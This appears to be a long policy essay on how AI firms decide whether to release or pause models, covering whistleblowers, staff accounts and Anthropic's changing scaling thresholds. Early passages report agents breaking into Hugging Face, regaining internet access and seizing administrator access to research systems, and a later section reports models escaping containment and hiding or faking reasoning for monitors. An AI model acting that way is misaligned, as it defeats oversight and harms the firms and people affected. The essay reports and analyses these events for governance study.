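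The argument starts with what a firm would know the morning after it caught a model misbehaving. It would have one incident, or a few, and more than one explanation. The model might have goals of its own, but it might also have misread its instructions or imitated something in its training data. Safety staff could not prove the worst explanation. The model would still be doing valuable work, and managers could treat catching it as evidence that the safeguards worked. Withdrawing it would have a definite cost, and rivals would keep running their own models. The firm would therefore be tempted to investigate, fix the flaw, train the model not to do it again and switch it back on.

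OpenAI handled its long-running model in almost the same way, but it paused access first and later restored only part of that access. It published its account on July 20, the same day its investigators linked OpenAI's own agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

The response to the overloaded server earlier that month also supports Shlegeris, but more weakly, because the people in charge didn't realise they were dealing with an escape. OpenAI's security team blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, and cybersecurity tests resumed. By July 8 the agents had regained internet access and rebuilt their message board.

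After the attack became known inside the company, OpenAI did more than the prediction would suggest. It began stopping the tests involved, quarantined the weights of the internal research model mainly responsible, and delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. But it had never meant to release that model, so it had no customers to lose. Sol, a commercial model, had a smaller part in the attack, reproducing an exploit and copying private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI's account of its response doesn't mention withdrawing Sol. A week after the disclosure, Altman was in Washington to push for a quick rollout of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

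It is also unclear how much of the August pause was due to the attack. Forlini reports that OpenAI told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the attack had made them more urgent. OpenAI also paused because it had doubts about Astra. The pause may have required both a demonstration and a prior commitment. Staff may also have had influence because they could quit. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.

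The incidents had less effect at the other firms. Anthropic maintained that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and Meta cited a mistake by its testing company.

The summer's incidents therefore mostly support Shlegeris in cases where the model had commercial value. They aren't a full test, because the agents were pursuing test scores, and a firm might react more strongly to a model that tried to copy itself permanently to outside computers. But these agents' actions were already serious, since they had broken into another company and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems.

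### Few staff have described winning a delay

The clearest public account comes from Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team, which looks for catastrophic dangers in the company's models. In February 2025, five members of the team were at a conference in California when a controlled trial indicated that the forthcoming Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help terrorists make biological weapons. Hvylya's *A bioweapons scare in a hotel room*, which relays an investigation by TIME, reports that they ran back to a hotel room and studied the results for hours. They still weren't sure whether the model was safe, and Anthropic held the release for 10 days.

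The team had some evidence for its concern. Anthropic has run several trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, some with only basic internet resources and others with Claude as well. The result didn't prove that the model was dangerous, but Anthropic still waited ten days. The delay was also modest and meant to answer a specific question. Hvylya doesn't report who asked for the delay or whether anyone objected.

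Other successes are harder to learn from. The OpenAI representative who described the fallback plan for GPT-4o had obtained a precaution rather than a delay. OpenAI's accounts of its pauses in 2026 are company statements, so they don't show whether safety staff had to persuade leaders or leaders already agreed with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, has publicly explained why GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, but not how the company reached its decision.

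Requests for delay probably succeed more often than these few accounts suggest. An employee who wins a ten-day delay usually still works at the firm and has little reason to talk to a reporter, and outsiders may never learn that the launch was late. Employees who lose such arguments have more reason to leave and speak out.

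## What do whistleblowers and departing employees say happened?

The most detailed insider accounts of release decisions are about OpenAI between 2022 and 2024. More employees have spoken out in 2026, and in more alarming terms, but mostly about where AI is heading rather than particular decisions.

### Helen Toner and the missing approvals

Helen Toner was on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. He returned within days. In May 2024, she said on the *TED AI Show* podcast that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

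Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes two episodes from the winter of 2022. Altman told the directors that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the panel's approval. Nobody mentioned the test during a six-hour board meeting, and the directors learned of it only when an employee stopped one of them in the hallway afterward.

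Toner checked the approvals herself, but she inferred Altman's intentions when she concluded that he sometimes lied. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed Altman's dismissal and found that it wasn't about product safety. Microsoft first told The New York Times that the Indian test had used none of OpenAI's models. It later admitted that the test had included an early version of GPT-4 and that the panel had not reviewed the test beforehand.

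OpenAI and Microsoft formally required a launch to be held by default until the panel approved it. The India launch team didn't get that approval, and the directors, who could have objected, didn't know.

### Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and the exit agreements

Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team that worked on controlling future superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He knew first-hand that his team had struggled to get computing power. His remark about products was a judgement on the whole company, and he didn't name a release that OpenAI should have held back. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

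Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had left OpenAI the month before because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. This was a prediction, but he also had exit paperwork in which OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

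Vox published the terms in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company then released former employees from the promise. Vox later published company documents that contained the clause and Altman's signature. The silence of people who left OpenAI before then is therefore not good evidence that they were satisfied.

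### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, and that many of the risks that worried them involved no illegal act. They didn't accuse anyone of specific wrongdoing.

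Current and former employees asked AI firms to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate open criticism. They also asked firms not to punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed debate was important, and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

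### A week to test GPT-4o

The account most relevant to the burden of proof appeared in The Washington Post in July 2024. Unnamed OpenAI employees said the company had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet its May launch date. It had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team who had arranged a fallback plan with the company's leaders agreed that time had been short, but said the team had completed its tests.

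The two sides largely agree on the facts but disagree over whether a week's evidence was enough, which is a question about the standard of proof. The launch team carried some of the burden of proof because it had to show test results. But OpenAI had already chosen the date, so the testers had a week to find a reason to stop the launch, and the model would have gone out if they had found nothing conclusive.

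### The departures of February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter. Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes him as saying that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He had worked there since 2023 and was presumably describing what he had seen, but he named no specific model or decision. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week and wrote in The New York Times that she had "deep reservations" about its strategy. She feared that advertising in ChatGPT could be used to manipulate people through what they had told it in private.

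Neither described a launch that their firm should have held back, so the firms had little to rebut. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, which covered the departures, added that most people at these companies were still confident they could steer the technology without serious damage to society.

### What staff wrote under Pacing the Frontier

Most of the people who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July 2026 still worked at AI firms. By the end of July 28, it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. Of these, 533 were from Anthropic employees and 330 from OpenAI employees. Two of the named signatories of the 2024 letter, Neel Nanda and Daniel Ziegler, also signed this one.

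Seventy signatories added comments, and a few describe working inside AI firms. Ethan Perez of Anthropic wrote that safety teams "have to sprint" to prevent new risks every few months. His colleague Jeremy Hadfield didn't think the current pace was dangerous, but had seen it pressure firms to cut corners on safety. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to the race. Xerxes Dotiwalla, also of Google, wrote that developers can test whether an AI behaves well but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. If he is right, a firm that has to show its model is safe cannot rely on behavioural tests alone.

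The letter is weak evidence of a conflict between staff and management, because managers such as Amodei and OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, signed it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some signatories had reservations, including Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who hoped that any new government powers wouldn't be "expansive or excessive".

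### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, who worked on training AI models, announced on September 8, 2026, that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote in a post that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" and that neither was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". More than 100 million people saw the post within a day or so.

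Some of what people attributed to Coxon came from others. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave the estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team there, said that more senior employees are more worried, and stressed that he was speaking for himself. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) distinguishes what each of the three said. The headline of *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) refers to what Coxon saw in three years at "the lab", but he spent those years across both firms and had been at Anthropic for only four months.

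Coxon had heard senior people express fears in private that they toned down for the press, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He had also worked with models that routinely detected when someone was testing them. But he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, he told Axios in an interview for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He expected that it would have to, because a company under pressure to race must "cut corners" or skip oversight steps. He told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, Gonzales (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

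Coxon's charge of irresponsibility is therefore about taking part in the race at all. He doesn't claim that Anthropic released a model it should have held back. Hubinger rated the risk from current models as low, and his figure reflects his worry about superintelligence rather than any release. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that the figure is his personal estimate, not a measurement or a company forecast.

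Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It also said it would welcome a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to pace the release of powerful models. OpenAI had not responded when the Associated Press published its story.

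### OpenAI's three dismissals and David Robinson

Around October 1, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". All three dispute this, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by people who help AI whistleblowers. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email because of a mistake by OpenAI's IT staff and had reported it within minutes. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations.

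OpenAI repeated its accusation without publishing evidence, and the researchers can't prove that they didn't disclose something, so an outsider can't tell who is right. If Balesni's account is accurate, the case also matters for release decisions, because outside evaluators depend on employees to explain what they are looking at, and employees will explain less if they fear for their jobs.

Two days later The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and called its culture "broken". He had led transparency work on the safety team, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Bot Mutiny reports that he also says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, so he knew what evidence the company published each time. He concluded from this work that OpenAI operates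 by trial and error, and that its failures are growing as its models become more capable.

Robinson wants AI firms to be as strict as nuclear power plants, whose operators have to satisfy a regulator before they start a reactor. He is thus asking firms to hold off by default until someone outside the firm has judged the evidence sufficient. According to 650 KENI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman responded that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it had paused training on its most advanced models until it had more safeguards.

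### Models that staff doubt their firms can release

On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two firms no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Her sources, more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the debates, said that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

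Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, and others wanted the firms to stop training new models. Staff at both firms were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Several employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, but Mills doesn't describe a case in which executives overruled a specific objection.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides. It also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

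### Who had to prove what?

Only the accounts of events from 2022 to 2024 show how the burden of proof worked in particular decisions. For both the Indian test and GPT-4o, the rules put at least part of the burden on the people who wanted to launch, but in practice they could go ahead with little or no proof.

The 2026 accounts don't establish that this still happens. At Anthropic, Sharma's remark about pressure comes closest to a complaint about how the firm makes decisions, and Coxon had seen no compromise on safety. Mills's report even suggests that people who want to launch a model now bear the burden of proof for its public release, since the firms have not released the models their staff doubt.

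The default seems to be different for internal use. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so at least some staff were working with such models while their colleagues debated whether anyone could control them. If a firm releases a model only after someone has shown that it is safe, but uses it internally until someone shows that it is dangerous, worried staff still carry the burden of proof for internal use, which worries many of them most.

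### How far to trust these accounts

Satisfied employees rarely resign in protest or call a reporter, so these accounts are not a representative sample. If Anthropic and OpenAI had 10,000 employees between them, Mills's two dozen sources would be about one in 400 even if they all worked at those firms, and some don't. Her report shows that serious people hold these doubts, but not how common the doubts are.

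The silence of other employees is also hard to interpret. Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any shares, and most people with worries would probably wait. Others have signed confidentiality agreements, or may have noticed what happened to the three OpenAI researchers. Because both worried and contented employees tend to keep quiet, outsiders can't work out the balance of opinion from the people who speak.

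Confidentiality also removes the details people would need to check a claim. Sharma wrote of pressure without saying who applied it or why, and Axios called the September warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but still took them seriously. Anonymous sources can give more detail, but readers can't judge whether a source attended a meeting or heard about it afterwards.

The objection that warnings also advertise a product is stronger before a share offering, such as the one Anthropic was preparing in September. It doesn't explain Coxon's behaviour well, because he had no Anthropic shares, though he still held some in OpenAI. It is harder to dismiss for people who stay at the firms. But Fortune (2026) counted at least four earlier occasions since 2023 when more senior people had given much the same warning, some of them long before either firm was close to selling shares to the public.

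The most reliable claims are those that a company later conceded or documents confirmed. Microsoft admitted the Indian test, Vox published the exit clause, and a member of OpenAI's preparedness team agreed there had been little time to test GPT-4o. Statements by named current employees, such as Hubinger and Marks, are the next most reliable, because these employees risk something by speaking and have no quarrel over a departure. All of this supports the view that OpenAI's checks were weaker in practice than on paper up to 2024. The evidence that either firm has since released a model over a well-founded objection is much weaker.

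### Which warnings are protected?

When an employee worries about a risk that involves no broken rule and has no estimated probability, whether they have any protection depends mainly on how specific the worry is and whom they tell.

| Protection | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom | Does it cover a worry with no broken rule and no number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reporting channel | Anthropic staff | Possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), an executive who doesn't report to the RSO, or a board member if the report is about the RSO | No |
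| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate | Yes, if the danger is specific and large enough |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US Senate bill | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Congress, federal authorities or managers | It would, but it isn't law |
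| EU whistleblower directive | People who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Their firm or the authorities, and in some cases the public | Only if it amounts to a breach |

Anthropic accepts anonymous reports of breaches of its policy. It promises to investigate them and to protect the people who make them from retaliation, and it updates its board every quarter. The channel does not cover an employee's concern that the policy itself is too weak or omits a danger.

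Anthropic separately promises not to use non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticism, in a way that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Anyone offered an agreement with such a clause can still disclose that the clause exists. This commitment rules out the kind of secret promise that OpenAI asked of Kokotajlo, and it covers concerns about conduct that breaks no rule. It doesn't allow anyone to publish confidential test results, which may be needed to make a concern convincing.

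SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to what the signatories of the 2024 letter wanted. An employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a risk covered by the act exists. The act covers risks that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously, update them every month and pass the reports to directors every quarter, so a warning is less likely to stop with the staff on call.

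The act also shifts the burden of proof in retaliation disputes. Once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the firm must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The act doesn't change how the firm assigns the burden of proof in release decisions, so the firm can still launch despite the employee's warning.

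Federal protection is patchier. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, and Legisletter's page on the bill shows it still in committee in June 2026. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027. The bill would let workers who suffer retaliation get their jobs back with double the lost pay. Grassley's office argues that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements now discourage AI workers from taking concerns even to Congress. Securities law does protect employees of listed companies who report that their firm has misled investors, and this has included Anthropic's staff since the company went public.

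The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee could report an ignored danger as a breach of that duty. The directive also allows people to go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. It may not help a researcher employed in San Francisco much.

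Suppose a tester at Heron's developer thinks the trial with 30 novices can't rule out that Heron doubles a novice's chance of making a biological weapon. She has no estimate of the probability of an attack, and the firm has broken no rule. SB 53 would probably protect her if she told the attorney general, because she can name the danger and give reasons for it. It wouldn't protect her if she told a newspaper. Coxon would have had trouble using the act, because he trained models rather than managing their risks, and he feared what Anthropic might do later. The act also wouldn't have covered the testers who found GPT-4o "slightly off", because they couldn't have named a catastrophe that might follow.

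## Can thresholds fixed in advance settle the question?

The tester who doubts Heron would have an easier case to make if her firm had already promised what to do with such a model. AI firms make these promises as if-then commitments. The firm names a dangerous ability before any of its models has it, and decides which safeguards a model with that ability would need. Staff test each new model for the ability. If they find it, the firm applies the safeguards, or delays the model if they aren't ready.

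If a threshold is fixed in advance, nobody has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Heron's developer might promise in January to put a filter on any model that raises novices' success rate by more than 10 percentage points. In June, staff would only have to argue about whether Heron does that, not about how many terrorists might try to use it. The promise is also easier to make in January, when nobody knows which launch it will delay and no executive has given customers a date.

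Fixing thresholds in advance works only if staff can tell whether a model has crossed one, and if the firm keeps its promise when that becomes expensive. Anthropic has had trouble with both. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, in September 2023, and that 11 others have followed.

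### From fixed tests to an affirmative case

Anthropic described its 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. It specified safeguards for the models it expected soon, up to ASL-3, but left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because the models that would need them were still several generations away.

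The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relied on tests chosen in advance, with a safety buffer. A model was supposed to trigger the tests while it was still about a sixfold scale-up short of the dangerous ability, so that it wouldn't reach that ability between two rounds of testing. A year later, Anthropic admitted that in one area it had relied on rough predictions instead of designing its tests to establish this buffer, though it thought the resulting risk was minimal. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold figure because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to show how large a buffer should be. Staff now had only to estimate informally how much further development would improve a model's results.

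The same revision replaced the preset tests with an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required staff to show that they had identified the most important ways someone could misuse the model, and to present strong evidence that it lacked the necessary skills. They also had to try to get dangerous results from a version without safety training, since a thief or a clever user might get around that training. If they couldn't make the case, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold, as it did with Claude Opus 4.

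The 2024 version was stricter than the first about the burden of proof, because a model could no longer clear the threshold just by scoring low on a fixed list of tests. But it gave the firm more discretion over the standard of proof. Anyone with the results can check whether a model scored above 50% on a named test, but Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer had to judge whether an affirmative case was good enough. Anthropic gave sensible reasons for the change, explaining that fixed tests can miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

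Version 2.2 also set out what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready. It could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if it couldn't secure them. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable as the original until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need these stronger restrictions.

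### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear event it could use to persuade governments and other firms to act. In biology, it instead found itself in the "zone of ambiguity", where neither its quick tests nor a long laboratory trial could show whether the risk was low or high.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that more than nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that models would cross early enough for firms to prevent serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to convince governments.

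The threshold worked inside the firm despite the ambiguity, because the policy resolved doubt in favour of safeguards. But the burden of proof was on Anthropic when it came to action by the whole industry, and Anthropic admits that its internal uncertainty made a "weak external case" for that. Heron's developer would have the same problem. Its trial with 30 novices in each group could justify a filter on its own model, but four more successes with Heron than without it would be weak grounds for asking Congress to restrict everyone's models.

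### Why Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause

Anthropic was able to apply ASL-3 safeguards when in doubt. The requirements at the next thresholds would have been much harder to meet. Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress would have needed at least security against thieves working for a state. The research organisation RAND considers it "currently not possible" to stop the most capable states when they make such a theft a top priority. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching these thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

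If the evidence at that point was as ambiguous as it had been in biology, Anthropic would have had to stop for years because of a danger it could neither rule out nor demonstrate. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed the commitment to stop. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other firms from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security against state-backed thieves and a "strong argument" that a highly capable model is safe are only recommendations.

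Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals for safety work. The firm grades itself on these goals but does not consider them hard commitments.

This changed what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to restrict a model if staff couldn't show that its safeguards were sufficient. Under version 3.0, it has to publish its reasoning, and executives then decide whether the benefits justify the risk. They can still refuse, but the policy requires them to delay only in some situations that depend on rivals. In April, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. It could always do that, but the old commitment mattered because it limited when the firm could carry on.

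### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Williams and Freund report critics' complaints that Anthropic made its commitment appear more binding than it was, and that some people now trust its other commitments less. Karnofsky concedes part of this, writing that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause unilaterally, and that the company is responsible for that impression.

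His defence is that Anthropic could always revise the policy, which had long contained an exception for reckless competitors. In 2023 this exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any rival about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The commitment had therefore been conditional for more than a year when Anthropic dropped it, although the condition was in a footnote.

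Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, adds that a voluntary pause was never one of their main goals. He wanted the policies to push firms to build safeguards, to try out rules that governments could later adopt, and to produce more agreement about the risks. He thinks that if Anthropic paused alone, without evidence that could convince others, people would see it as a false alarm. He also worries about rules that burden a firm heavily but make it only slightly safer, because staff may follow only the letter of such rules and come to resent safety work in general.

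These are good arguments that the change was wise, but they only partly answer the charge that Anthropic broke a promise. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2023 because of its policy would have seen in it an exception for a global emergency, but none for ordinary competition. Anthropic deserves some credit for changing the policy openly before it reached the demanding thresholds, rather than in the week of a launch.

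Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic could have kept the commitment and either fallen behind or used the exception. Using the exception would have encouraged the firm to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer a firm that admits it won't pause. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they note that the firm largely judges its own progress. They were less worried than other critics partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

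### Drawing a line for automated AI research

Anthropic wants to know when AI is doing enough AI research to speed up progress dramatically, because the other dangers could then arrive before anyone has prepared for them. It has redefined this threshold several times.

| Version | What counts as crossing the line | What Anthropic promised to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025, lower line | Fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Apply ASL-3 security and make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels |
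| 2.2, May 2025, upper line | Dramatically accelerating the growth of models' effective scale | Apply at least ASL-4 security, and probably make an affirmative case |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, but clearly about the progress of AI rather than the productivity of researchers | No major change |
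| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, but AI that only makes up for a slowdown doesn't count | No major change |

Anthropic abolished the lower threshold just as it was becoming hard to show that its models were below it. On February 10, 2026, the firm concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3.0 of its policy removed the threshold two weeks later. Opus 4.6 was probably not the main reason, since Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy for about a year. Anthropic also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, which covered some of what an affirmative case would have covered.

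Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, relative to both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

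Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses 3 times as much computing power and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so the effective scale of its models grows 9-fold. A year at double the rate would multiply that scale by 9 × 9, or 81, rather than by 18. Making researchers twice as productive might achieve much less, because progress doesn't necessarily double when one of its inputs does. Readers had noticed that version 3.0 could mean either kind of doubling, and the April revision chose doubling the rate of progress, which is harder to reach.

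The July revision addressed a different case, in which progress would have fallen to half its usual pace but AI tools brought it back to normal. AI would have doubled the pace, although progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count as crossing the threshold, because the trend might simply continue and the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. That is reasonable, but it means a firm could depend on AI for half its progress and still be below the threshold.

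### On which side of the line is Anthropic?

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of less than 2. METR checked this against the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But it thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not.

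The measurements aren't precise enough to settle this. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR later estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That range can't show whether the true figure is above or below 2. Outsiders can't check the figure well either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

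When the evidence is this unclear, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless staff could show that it was far enough below, and a factor of 1.97 would hardly have been far enough below 2. Under version 3.4, the firm considers the research threshold met "if we determine" that it has been. The burden has therefore moved to those who think Anthropic has crossed the threshold, who now have to convince the firm.

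Anthropic eventually told investors, in an amended prospectus on November 10, that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published its view that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected acceleration. This makes sense because test results can show that research has sped up only after the research has happened. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only afterwards.

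Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination. The prospectus doesn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. Under the policy, the firm now has to pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, use AI to search the logs for threats, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish reports for outside review, but it doesn't have to pause. Anthropic told investors it was still evaluating the implications, and by December 2 it had not replaced version 3.4.

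The episode gives some support to one argument for dropping the commitment to pause, which is that a firm will be more honest about crossing a line if it doesn't then have to stop. Anthropic declared the threshold met while most of the evidence was still open to dispute. But securities law may be part of the reason, since companies can be sued for misleading investors. The declaration also had little consequence for Anthropic because the policy didn't require a halt.

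### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind draw the line

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a higher threshold than Anthropic's for its most serious level of AI self-improvement, which it calls Critical. A model reaches that level if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. A firm whose research had become three times as fast could therefore be over Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's. OpenAI's response is stricter, though, because its framework requires a halt at Critical.

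Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and another for AI that could fully automate a research team's work at a comparable cost. Reaching a level triggers a review of the case for safety rather than an automatic halt. The three firms worry about much the same danger, but the same model could trigger a halt at one and only a report at another.

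### What thresholds have changed inside the firm

The best evidence that thresholds work is the filter Anthropic built to meet the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky believes that without something like the Responsible Scaling Policy, the firm would not have made its models as hard to trick into helping with weapons. Researchers gave priority to the filter because the policy required it. Other teams then had to build it into products, keep its running costs down, handle complaints from customers whose legitimate questions it blocked, and get partner companies to use it. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a shared goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer coordinated the work. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, which makes his account more credible.

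A firm can also prepare without threatening itself with a pause. One goal in Anthropic's Roadmap was to find ways around its own biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system. About a month later, Anthropic declared the research threshold met, and better testing of this kind was one of the measures it had planned for that point. But this is only one goal, and Anthropic chose it because it seemed achievable.

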